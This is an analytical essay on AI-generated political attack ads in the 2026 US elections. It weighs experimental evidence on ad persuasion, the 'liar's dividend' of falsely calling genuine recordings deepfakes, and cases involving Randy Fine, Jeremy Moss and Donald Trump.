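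AI notices may work better if they also disclose the intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot built to persuade them. Telling people prominently that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference, and their views still moved by 13.1 points. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions and its aim of persuading them, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Viewers would probably learn less from a similar notice on an attack ad, because they already know what the ad is for.

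### How much an ad usually moves voters

Most political ads have very small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Each week, randomly chosen participants watched campaign ads while the rest watched a car insurance ad. On average, a campaign ad moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones.

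If ratings on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is a guess, 0.05 points is less than 0.04 standard deviations. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, the deepfake's effect on warned participants was more than 25 times as large. That doesn't make deepfakes 25 times as powerful as ordinary ads, because participants had first heard of John Carter a few minutes earlier, while nearly everybody had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by 2016.

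Voters' minds are also hardest to change in presidential races. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, compared results from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects further down the ballot. One of them wrote in The Conversation that the effect in Senate races was twice that in presidential races. All the AI-generated ads discussed here were for races below the presidency, so the 2016 figures are probably somewhat too low for them.

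Online ads may have even less effect. In a study of about 63,000 people, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, 2026) removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Those users voted at the same rate as the others and thought no differently of the candidates. The results rule out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

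Those ads often had a purpose other than persuasion. Allcott and colleagues report that 46 percent of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations and 26 percent tried to persuade, and that campaigns mostly showed their ads to their own supporters. An AI-generated video that pleases people who already dislike its target could pay for itself through donations without winning any votes, although the study found no detectable effect on donations either.

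A research brief from the Cato Institute cites an earlier estimate that television ads yield 6 votes per $1,000. By this rough measure, the $137 million spent in 2026 would have won about 820,000 votes across 34 states, less than 1 percent of the votes in a recent midterm. Opposing ads would have cancelled some of these gains. Ordinary ads would have won roughly the same number of votes for the same money. If AI made an ad 10 percent more persuasive, AI itself would account for only about 82,000 votes.

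### Whether AI makes an ad stronger

Nobody knows whether AI adds those 10 percent or takes some away. KSL reports that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as genuine videos in the Utah Valley University experiment with the fictional housing measure. If that holds for campaign ads, a synthetic candidate would sway viewers about as much as a real recording of the same words. That would greatly help sponsors such as the NRSC and the Collins campaign, which had no recording to use.

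In a study of commercial advertising, by contrast, AI-generated ads performed worse than human-made ones. The research firm Ipsos and two Syracuse University professors tested 10 ads of each kind on 3,000 American consumers, using Ipsos's ad-testing product. Greenwood (2026), in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, reports that the AI ads were 14 percent weaker on a measure of short-term effectiveness and 17 percent weaker on long-term benefit to the brand. Viewers preferred the human-made ads even though 40 percent could not tell whether AI was behind an ad and only 25 percent identified an AI ad with some confidence.

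The participants were judging brands rather than candidates. The comparison also favoured the human ads, because the AI ads were remakes, produced from briefs that the researchers wrote from the brands' original ads. With only ten ads on each side, a couple of dull remakes could account for much of the gap. The AI ads did best when they were direct, with a clear problem and a solution, and most attack ads are direct. A brand also has less to gain than a campaign from a fake video of a rival confessing to something.

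AI could weaken a political ad by annoying voters. Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps told Axios that Ken Paxton might have done better to present Talarico's quotes on their own than to get drawn into the general backlash against AI. FiftyPlusOne goes further and argues that growing evidence suggests such ads may backfire. The New York University experiment on disclaimers partly supports this, since labels lowered viewers' opinion of the sponsor. In the Ipsos study, though, most consumers who learned that an ad was AI-generated said it did not affect their opinion of the brand.

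In a two-candidate race, an attack ad helps its sponsor only if it hurts the target more than the sponsor. Paxton could lose votes over an ad because he was on the ballot. Citizens for Sanity and the super PAC that mocked Brown were not on the ballot, so voters who disliked their methods had no obvious way to punish them. If deepfakes do cause a backlash, campaigns have a reason to leave the most aggressive ones to outside groups.

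### Talarico's win, Massie's loss and the Batman of Los Angeles

Talarico won the Texas Senate race, although he was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country. One AI-generated ad described by PolitiFact shows him preaching in the middle of a street while a woman hurries three children past him. He could have won whether the ads lost him two points, had no effect, or were so unpleasant that they helped him, so his win doesn't show that they failed. Determining their effect would require knowing how many votes he would have received without them.

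His survival isn't surprising either. Sponsors spend money attacking candidates who might win, so the candidates deepfaked most often will tend to be strong ones in close races. Many of them would win whether or not the ads worked.

It is unclear whether the hotel ad contributed to Thomas Massie's defeat in the Kentucky primary, though Massie himself concluded that it did. He also had a Trump-backed opponent, and even if all the ads against him together were decisive, that would not show how much the hotel ad contributed, or whether a version with actors would have done the same. Ads might well matter more in a primary, where voters cannot fall back on party loyalty, but the 2016 experiments do not support this. Primary ads did slightly worse than general election ads, though the difference was within the margin of error.

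The Los Angeles mayoral race shows how quickly verdicts on the effectiveness of AI ads can change with the vote count. AI videos supporting Spencer Pratt, a Republican television personality, drew millions of views. Most of the videos came from people outside his campaign, and some depicted him as Batman. Washington Monthly (2026) reported that Time called the ads "often effective" when Pratt seemed to be heading for the November run-off. About a week later, news outlets declared that he had lost, and Washington Monthly suggested that "natural intelligence" might still have the advantage.

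In *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, a commentary for the California news site CalMatters, Amos (2026) asks whether the spending was effective. Many of the Californian ads were humorous exaggerations, including one that shows Steve Hilton, who lost the race for governor, as a gladiator before a cheering crowd. Such ads were hardly a test of deepfakes, because the scenes were obviously not real.

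Adding up wins and losses across all the races would not show whether AI ads changed votes. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found that challengers' campaigns produced significantly more AI content than incumbents'. Challengers usually lose, so if they also used more AI in 2026, candidates who used it would have a poor record even if it had helped every one of them. Party would distort the totals in a similar way, because Republicans sponsored about four-fifths of the AI-generated ads that Wesleyan found, and they held the presidency, whose party usually does badly in midterms.

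### What a field experiment would need

A proper test would randomly assign voters to see an AI-generated ad, an ordinary ad with the same message, or neither. The Brown ad would suit this test well, because the super PAC could have filmed a lookalike at a real party. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of using AI, and comparing each with the third would show the effect of each ad. A fourth group could see the AI version with a prominent AI label. Researchers would then ask separately what people believed had happened, how they felt about the candidate and how they voted.

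Most deepfake experiments have a few hundred participants, which is too few to detect the likely effect of an ad on votes. If an ordinary ad moves the vote by 0.7 points in an evenly split race, researchers would need about 80,000 voters in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. An AI version that was 30 percent stronger would move the vote by only about 0.2 points more, and detecting that difference would take nearly a million voters in each group. Asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would reduce these numbers a lot, but researchers would still need far more than a few hundred participants.

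Researchers can use official results in place of some interviews. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment with online ads that received more than 1.1 million impressions. They compared the Democratic vote share across precincts and found a small effect. Precinct results show how people voted without relying on their memory or honesty, but not whether anybody believed the ad.

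The effects of famous ads are the hardest to measure in an experiment. The NRSC's Talarico video was on national news, so many Texans assigned not to receive the ad would have seen it anyway, and the experiment would underestimate its effect. It would be much easier to test a little-known ad on streaming television, where a sponsor can choose which households receive it.

Campaigns also have little interest in helping researchers. The New Republic points out that no candidate will willingly stop running ads to find out whether they work. But a sponsor could compare an AI-generated ad with an ordinary one without giving up any airtime, because every household would still get one of the two. The sponsor would also learn which version to buy more of.

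### Seventy-eight deepfakes from 2024

The best-known argument against worrying about AI-generated ads comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed all 78 cases in a WIRED database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to speak to voters.

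For the other 39, including four financial scams, they estimated that similar content would never have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire could have used an impersonator. In India, somebody made Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" from a video.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that misinformation was never limited by a shortage of fakes. Reaching people is harder than making fakes, and AI does not make it easier. Most people who accept a false story already agree with its message and will accept even a crude fake, while opponents will reject even a good one.

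The 2026 campaign has made their cost estimate out of date. Without AI, the NRSC would have needed a very good lookalike and a voice actor, or expensive visual effects, to make the Talarico video's 85 seconds of close-up, and it couldn't have done that for a few hundred dollars. Their description of AI as a marginal tool is also out of date, at least in the United States.

The argument about reach has held up well. Most of the $137 million went on showing the ads to people, which cost as much as showing any other ad. Cheap fakes are also still useful, as Talarico's critics showed when they quoted his remark about a welcome mat but left out the part about a lock. Kapoor and Narayanan's central claim, that better tools would not make misinformation more effective, has not been refuted, because nobody has shown that the AI-generated ads of 2026 persuaded more people than ordinary ads would have.

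They say their claim about demand may apply best to close, polarised contests in which both sides have already reached the voters. It is weaker for some of these races, such as those for lieutenant governor, because a voter who has never heard of a candidate has no existing opinion for a fake to confirm or contradict.

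## The liar's dividend: the argument and the experiments

A politician can benefit from the liar's dividend without using AI, by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) named this benefit in *Deep Fakes*. They wrote mostly about the harm done when people believe fabricated videos, but added that some of the most dangerous lies are denials.

*Deep Fakes* argues that as fakes become convincing and easy to make, the public learns about them, partly from people who want to protect it. Someone caught on a genuine recording can then call it a deepfake, and an audience that has learned to doubt video finds the denial easier to believe. According to the paper, the dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

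Chesney and Citron also described a bolder method, in which the liar produces a fake video that seems to contradict the accusation. They thought it risky wherever journalists or experts might expose the forgery. A bare denial is easier and leaves no forged file for anyone to examine.

In 2018 all this was a prediction. Chesney and Citron expected liars to benefit from people's existing distrust of the news and tendency to believe whatever suits them. They did not estimate how large the dividend would be, or how much of it would come from AI rather than from habits that politicians could already exploit.

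### How much a denial is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the argument exact. Let f be the share of damaging clips that are fake, and d the chance that somebody caught in a genuine clip denies it. Assume that everyone falsely shown in a fake denies it too. The chance that a denied clip really is fake is then

f / (f + (1 − f)d)

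A politician's denial is much easier to believe when fakes are more common. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 damaging clips, everyone shown in a fake denies it, and so do half the people caught in genuine clips. If 1 percent of the clips are fake, there are 10 honest denials and 495 false ones, so only about 2 percent of the denied clips are fake. If 20 percent are fake, there are 200 honest denials and 400 false ones, and the share rises to 33 percent.

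The table gives the chance that a denied clip is fake for other values. All the numbers are invented, because nobody has measured f or d.

| Share of damaging clips that are fake | 1 in 10 guilty people deny | Half deny | 9 in 10 deny | All deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 22% | 20% |

A denial is most convincing when few guilty people make one. If every guilty person denies, the chance that the clip is fake falls back to f, because a denial no longer distinguishes the innocent from the guilty. False denials should therefore become less effective as more politicians make them, at least with voters who notice how often politicians do so. Guilty politicians still have a strong reason to deny, because in this model everyone shown in a fake denies it, so silence amounts to a confession.

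Even if every politician denied every damaging clip, a voter who thinks 20 percent of such clips are fake would still give each one a one-in-five chance of being fake. That doubt hurts anyone who relies on recordings as evidence, and it would remain if nobody ever lied about a recording again.

Voters don't know f, so they respond to the share of clips they *believe* to be fake. A month of news stories about deepfakes can raise that estimate even if the number of fakes stays the same. Voters can't work out f from the campaign's spending figures either. AI-generated ads accounted for about 2 percent of known ad spending, but most ads, with or without AI, are not presented as footage of a politician doing something disgraceful.

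Voters can also judge the clip for themselves, but this helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a voter starts from the example's 33 percent chance that the clip is fake, and judges clips as well as the average American did in the test with everyday scenes. If the clip looks fake to her, the chance rises to about 46 percent, and if it looks real, the chance falls to about 23 percent. She is still far from sure either way, and her doubt may be enough for a politician who only wants to keep her vote.

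### Four old scandals and two kinds of denial

The main experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers chose four politicians, two from each party, who no longer held or sought office, to avoid influencing real votes.

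In two of the experiments, some participants watched a subtitled video of the remark, about ten seconds long, and others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text. Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a denial written by the researchers. Afterwards they rated how far they agreed that they would support the politician, defend him or her against critics, vote for him or her, and donate money. The researchers combined the four ratings into one measure of support.

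The experiments tested two kinds of denial. The first sows doubt about information in general. It was based partly on a remark by Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, about an Amnesty International report, "You can forge anything these days." The second rallies supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. It was based partly on the case of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called damaging audio tapes of himself phony and accused his enemies of releasing them to spoil a public ceremony.

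The effects below are in standard deviations of the support measure, compared with politicians who said nothing.

| Experiment | Form of the scandal | Denial that sows doubt | Denial that rallies supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | +0.14 |
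| Four experiments pooled | Text | +0.17 | +0.21 |

Denials worked against scandals reported in text. In the February 2021 experiment, about 44 percent of participants who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either denial. In the November 2022 experiment, denials lowered that share from 58 to about 49 percent.

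A denial helped most on one question, where it added 0.26 to 0.29 points on a five-point scale. That is more than five times the average effect of the 2016 campaign ads on opinion of their targets, though those ads were about much better-known politicians. Participants also read the denial moments after learning of the scandal. In a campaign, it might come a day later, after many people had stopped paying attention, or supporters might repeat it for weeks.

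Schiff and colleagues had expected rallying to work mainly on the politician's own party and doubt to work mainly on independents, but both kinds of denial appealed to a much wider range of people. Rallying raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's party and by 0.17 among members of the opposing party. On average, these opponents went from strongly disagreeing that they would support the politician to disagreeing, which would rarely change a vote.

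### Whether people believed the denial

The evidence is mixed on whether these gains came from people no longer believing the scandal. Three of the experiments that compared denials with silence found no clear change in belief. In another, in November 2022, people were asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent after either denial. The plainer question is probably the better measure, and its result supports Chesney and Citron's account. Denials may also help because some voters like a politician who fights back or shares their low opinion of the press.

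Denials did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence, but trust had little room to fall. Only 23 to 33 percent of the people who saw no denial said they trusted the media.

In an October 2021 experiment, 2,996 participants read about a politician's scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial, or a denial that sowed doubt about information in general. The doubt-sowing denial earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians could say "I never said that" long before deepfakes, and on this evidence, adding a remark about misinformation gains them little or nothing. Schiff and colleagues suggest that even plain denials may work better now because people have become used to fakes. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because no comparable experiment was run before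 fakes became familiar.

In one of the 2021 experiments, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support. This was an easy test, because the gain was only about 0.08 standard deviations. The experiment also showed the correction to everyone who had read the denial, which no newspaper can do.

### Why video was different

Denials failed against video in three of the four comparisons. The simplest explanation is that people find it hard to disbelieve what they have watched, and in 2021 most had probably never seen a good deepfake of a politician.

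The wording of the denials may also account for some of the gap between text and video. Participants who read about the scandal saw the politician deny that the story was true, while those who watched it saw the politician claim that the video was a deepfake. As Schiff and colleagues point out, the second claim is more specific and harder to accept, because it requires somebody to have made a fake.

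Finding no clear effect also doesn't rule out a small one. The 2021 experiment had roughly 420 people in each of its video groups, too few to reliably detect a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. The gap between text and video in that experiment was only just statistically significant.

The exception in November 2022 is harder to dismiss, because with about 700 people in each group, chance alone would seldom produce a gain of 0.14. The share of participants who had not heard of software that fakes video fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022, which fits the prediction that the dividend grows as the public learns about such software. But the later experiment took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was high, and its participants came from a different survey company and may have watched more attentively. Greater awareness should also have made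 the denial that sowed doubt more effective, but it didn't.

None of the five experiments tested audio without pictures, a serious gap because many damaging recordings are phone calls or secretly taped conversations. Players in the voice-detection game rejected more than a third of the genuine recordings, so a politician might well find it easier to disown a tape than a video, though nobody has measured the difference.

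### Newer experiments

The last of these experiments took place in 2022, before the public could generate a realistic video of a speech by typing a sentence. The finding that denials work poorly against video is therefore the one most likely to be out of date. But people who watch without suspicion still tend to accept what they see, as most viewers of the deepfakes in the Utah experiment did, so they should also believe genuine videos until somebody raises a doubt.

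Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, call the reassuring conclusion about video premature. In an online study in early 2024, they showed 182 people, most of them German students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

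The false denial worked much better than the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 after the denial and 2.97 after the apology. For Comey, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The average gap is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage of denying over apologising that Schiff and colleagues had found with text.

Most of that difference probably comes from the apology. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted to something that bears directly on competence, which the participants were rating. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician said nothing, so their experiment can't show whether the denial helped or the apology hurt. The case also favoured a liar, because the participants mostly did not know the politicians or how they normally sounded, and slowing down ordinary footage can make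 anybody seem to slur.

The experiment does show that a denial can change what people think of a genuine video. Participants rated how likely the clip was to have been manipulated, again from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning undecided. For Phelan's clip, the average was 5.21 after the denial and 4.09 after the apology. So even people who read an apology for the behaviour in the video were, on average, undecided about whether it was genuine. The question came with a definition of deepfakes, which may have made participants suspicious.

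In the researchers' analysis, belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings, or about a sixth. As in the American experiments, much of a denial's effect seems not to depend on persuading people that the evidence is false.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study from Sudan, is rare in examining a denial that a politician really made. It compares reactions to two posts, one containing a deepfake and the other a politician's false claim that an authentic recording of him was AI-made. People trusted the false claim less than the deepfake, and fewer were deceived by it, but they were more uncertain about it. This suggests that a liar may find it easier to confuse the public than to convince it, though the comparison is loose because the posts came from different people and dealt with different matters.

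Neither of these studies repeats the American experiments with today's voters. Researchers could run the most useful next test fairly cheaply by showing a large sample of Americans the same four clips and denials, including a group that sees no response, and adding an audio version.

### Warnings that spoil real videos

Chesney and Citron's argument also depends on what happens when the public learns about deepfakes, before anyone lies. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested that step in two experiments in 2020. In a short text above a video, they warned some participants that computers could now convincingly manipulate videos so that people appeared to say things they had never said. They did not say that the video itself was fake. Other participants saw the video without the warning.

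In one experiment with about 1,400 people, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half the participants saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the video was fake. The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the warning helped people tell the videos apart.

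The other experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who accepted that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, even though he had denied nothing.

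The warning sat directly above the clip, so many people would reasonably take it as a hint about the clip itself. A news report about deepfakes seen days earlier would probably have a weaker effect on how people judge any one video. Ternovski and colleagues caution that their result applies to alarming messages of this kind and may not extend to every way of informing people. But a politician's denial is quite similar to their warning, because it comes with the clip and can consist entirely of true statements, such as that deepfakes exist and are hard to spot.

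This does not necessarily contradict the finding that sowing doubt did nothing against video, because the two sets of experiments measured different things. One measured whether people thought a clip was fake, and the other measured whether they would support the person in it. A voter may become a little less sure that a video is real without thinking any better of the politician. People may also discount a warning about deepfakes when it comes from the person with the most to gain if the video is fake.

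Ternovski and colleagues connect their results with earlier work by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who concluded in 2020 that political deepfakes were more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Among those whose version ended before the makers revealed that it was fake, 35 to 37 percent did not know whether Obama had ever used the insult, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the reveal. About 16 percent overall believed he had used it, and this share hardly differed between the versions.

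People who were uncertain also reported less trust in news on social media. The effect was tiny, though it is often cited as evidence that deepfakes erode trust in general. The extra uncertainty from the deceptive versions lowered average trust by about 0.015 points on a four-point scale. One video could hardly do more, and the experiment didn't test what hundreds would do. It also measured uncertainty about a fake, which is a fairly sensible reaction. For the liar's dividend, the Romney result is more troubling.

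Some ways of informing people may do better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. The important question is whether such training also makes people reject genuine clips. Before the 2024 election, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, warned readers about both deepfakes and false claims of them. This is sensible because a voter who expects false denials will believe d to be high and so give each denial less weight.

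### Persily and Kreps on the larger harm

Nate Persily, a co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios in September 2026 that he worries more about bad actors dismissing real material as deepfakes than about AI-made media deceiving people. He also expects that as people consume more artificial media, they will find it harder to tell true from false and may care less about the difference.

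The experiments don't yet support that ranking, because judged by a single exposure, a fake looks more dangerous than a denial. In research by Barari, Lucas and Munger, which WashU summarises, deepfakes made with older technology convinced over 40 percent of a representative sample that a fictitious scandal had occurred. In the American experiments, false denials of video evidence produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations at best, and most produced no measurable gain.

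Persily's view is stronger if the comparison covers more than one exposure. A sponsor has to make each fake and pay to show it, while a politician can deny any number of genuine recordings for free. A campaign can usually rebut a fake within hours, with the candidate as a witness. But if voters stop accepting recordings, it becomes much harder to hold anyone to account for things said in private, where a recording may be the only evidence. An effect that was small in 2022 may also have grown since. Persily is predicting how voters will behave after years of convincing fakes, and no experiment on a single clip can test that.

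Sarah Kreps worries about voters so tired of being vigilant that they presume everything is fake. For such voters, f in the formula is close to 100 percent. A politician caught on tape would not need to lie about it, because these voters would already have dismissed the tape. This would be a greater loss than the liar's dividend, and it would also hurt an honest candidate, because voters would doubt genuine footage of her achievements as much as genuine footage of her rival's misconduct.

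There is little sign that many Americans had gone that far by 2026. In the detection tests, people who had been told to expect fakes still accepted most of the genuine material. Kreps's prediction is more plausible in a milder form, in which tired voters might stop checking and accept whichever answer suits their side.

### Denial before AI

Sceptics reply that politicians have always made excuses for embarrassing stories, and their supporters have always rejected such stories, without needing deepfakes. Fouts called his tapes phony in 2017, although experts had confirmed them, and in the same year Spain's foreign minister claimed that some of the photographs of police violence in Catalonia were fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger found that people tended to doubt scandals that hurt their own party, whatever form the evidence took. If a voter would have rejected a recording anyway, AI gives her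 a different reason for rejecting it but doesn't change her vote.

The formula can account for such voters. Suppose half the people caught in genuine clips deny them, and a loyal supporter believes that 50 percent of the damaging clips of her party's politicians are fake. After a denial, she puts the chance that the clip is fake at 67 percent. An opponent who starts from 2 percent ends up at about 4 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they started with different beliefs. Party loyalty shaped such beliefs long before the software for faking clips existed.

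The comparison with a plain denial is the best experimental support for the sceptics, since mentioning misinformation added so little to "I never said that". But their reply does not explain why denials also persuaded people with no party loyalty. In the experiments with text, independents responded about as strongly to the rallying denial as members of the politician's own party did. Independents are the voters whose beliefs AI is most likely to change, because they have no partisan reason to think that damaging clips are usually fake and may judge how common fakes are from the news. For scandals caught on video, it is still unknown whether a false denial persuades anyone beyond the politician's own side.

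## Genuine recordings dismissed as AI

There are few documented cases from the 2026 campaign of a politician dismissing a genuine recording as AI. In the clearest one, Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, suggested that a doorbell video of him might be AI-made, though there is strong evidence that it was real. Jeremy Moss, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called a damaging audio clip a fabrication, but nobody has established whether it was. President Trump, who wasn't on the ballot, cast doubt on images from the war with Iran. No poll or experiment seems to have measured whether voters believed any of these claims. Nate Persily's warning that politicians would dismiss real material as deepfakes therefore mostly remained a prediction in this election.

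### Randy Fine and the mailbox

On 16 August 2026, two days before the Republican primary in Florida's 6th congressional district, a doorbell camera in Ormond Beach filmed a bearded man in sunglasses, a Randy Fine campaign shirt and a "Defend the Border" cap. *What We Know About Ring Video Showing Man Looking Through Mailbox* (Payne, 2026) reports that he rang the bell and then flipped through the mail in the homeowner's mailbox. The homeowner posted the video on Facebook and asked who the man was. Dan Bilzerian, who was running against Fine in the primary, shared it the next day and accused Fine of a felony. The footage doesn't show the man taking anything, and The Daily Beast's *MAGA Rep Cornered on Creepy Mailbox Video* (2026) concluded that the man probably hadn't broken the law.

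On primary day, the entertainment news site TMZ reported that Fine's office had confirmed he was the man in the video, according to the local radio station 93.1 Coast Country (*Randy Fine Appears to Look Into Ormond Mailbox While Canvassing*, 2026). Fine won the primary with 58 percent of the vote.

Thirteen days later a TMZ reporter asked Fine about the video, and he replied, "I'm not sure it was even real." He said his office had only told TMZ that the man looked like him. *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) quotes him as adding, "It might have been an AI video." When the reporter objected that it did not look AI-generated, Fine said, "I'm not saying it is, I'm saying I don't remember doing that." He said he had knocked on 500 doors. TMZ's *Rep. Randy Fine Refuses to Admit To Video Allegedly Showing Him Looking* (2026) reports that he also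 said there were dozens of fake videos of him in the last two weeks of the race, and that he accepted this one could be real.

The best evidence against Fine's suggestion is his own office's confirmation, but TMZ is the only source for it. Neither his campaign nor his congressional office answered Payne. The police incident report contains Fine's name only because the homeowner supplied it "after doing some digging," and a city spokeswoman said no authority had confirmed who the man was.

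The rest of the evidence also suggests that the video of Fine is real. The homeowner did not know who the man was when she posted it, and somebody faking a video to damage Fine would surely have named him. Fine also wore the same shirt and cap in a campaign video he posted on 18 August, though this proves little by itself because a forger could have copied the outfit from earlier footage.

Fine probably gained little from raising the possibility of AI. He had already won the primary, the incident was minor, and his answer put the mailbox back in the news. But the answer was hard to disprove, because nobody can show that he remembers one porch out of 500, and AI could explain a video of something he doesn't remember doing.

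### Jeremy Moss and an untraced audio clip

The people who shared the 25-second Michigan clip identified the voice in it as Moss's. The speaker says that the whole purpose of his campaign is to keep America supporting Israel, and that "America is not our homeland." The clip appeared on Reddit in November 2025. NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* (2026) attributes the post to Track AIPAC, a group opposed to the pro-Israel lobby, but the group told Goodwin that an impostor ran the forum. Few people noticed the clip until Aisha Farooqi, one of Moss's opponents in the Democratic primary, reposted it on 21 July 2026. Moss beat her two weeks later by more than 26,000 votes.

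Another advocacy group then posted the clip with captions about Israel using the United States as a "pawn," which the speaker never says. That version drew at least 1.5 million views. In mid-August Moss wrote that the audio was "manipulated and unsourced" and contained things he "never would say." He later told the Detroit News that it was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication."

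Of Moss's two explanations, stitching would mean that the clip put words he really spoke in a misleading order, while complete fabrication would mean that he spoke none of them. His spokesperson did not tell Goodwin whether Moss denied particular statements in the clip. Ethan Baker, his Republican opponent, suggested that Moss might have been denying only the false captions.

Farooqi had said that "a simple audio analysis" could confirm the voice was his, but two analyses did not confirm it. Hany Farid examined the clip for the Washington Post and found no sign of AI generation or splicing, and a second investigator's software did not flag it either. But a human impersonator would also leave no trace of AI, and neither of them compared the voice with known recordings of Moss. They also could not say who made the recording or whether the excerpt left out important context.

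These findings make an AI fake less likely, but they don't show that Moss lied. It would be wrong to count the clip as either a case of the liar's dividend or an exposed deepfake.

The doubt did not obviously help Moss either. The streamer Hasan Piker discussed the clip on 20 August, in remarks about American Jews that top Democrats and Republicans condemned, and the argument spread into Michigan's Senate race. Goodwin thinks the uncertainty helped the episode fester. A politician who wants a story to end may be worse off when a recording's authenticity is unresolved than when experts have firmly identified it as fake.

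### Trump and "blame AI"

The case most like Fine's happened a year earlier. A video circulated of items dropping from an upstairs window of the White House, and the president's press team seemed to confirm that it was real. Hours later, on 2 September 2025, Trump told reporters that it had to be fake and that AI had created it (Newsday, 2025). He also remarked that people "blame AI" to cover up bad things, which is a fair description of the liar's dividend (Smith, 2025, *Trump says the video of garbage bags dropped out of a White*).

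In both cases staff had spoken before the politician did, so reporters could contradict him immediately. The same denial would be much harder to disprove if press offices learned to wait for the politician to speak first.

Trump had denied real footage more flatly before the 2024 election. The Lincoln Project, a political action committee that moderate Republicans founded to oppose him, ran an ad showing his blunders, including the time he called Paradise, California, "Pleasure." He wrote on Truth Social that the group was using AI in its "Fake television commercials." The Sun Journal points out that news organisations had covered the incidents widely at the time and that many independent observers had witnessed them. This is the easiest of the denials described here to disprove, because nobody needed to examine the ad to check it.

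Trump also wrote that Fox News "shouldn't run these ads." Because the ad came from an outside group, a station could lawfully have dropped it, either because it believed him or because it wanted to avoid a fight. A false denial can therefore help a politician even if no voter believes it, by leading a broadcaster to drop the ad.

In 2026 Trump told Fox News that images showing evidence of an American strike on an Iranian school could have been faked. Goodwin cites this as another example of a politician using AI to cast doubt on events. The stakes were far higher than in the case of the bags at a window, but Trump made a weaker claim, saying only that the images could have been faked. Almost any image could be fake, so proof that one picture is authentic makes such a statement less relevant without making it false.

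### Doubts raised by other people

People other than the speaker can also question a recording. In 2023 Tesla was facing a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which its self-driving feature was switched on. Its lawyers argued that a recording of Elon Musk speaking at a 2016 conference might be a deepfake, because famous people are frequent targets. The recording had been on YouTube for years. *«Είναι AI»*, by the Greek technology writer Βλαχάκης (2026), recounts that the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

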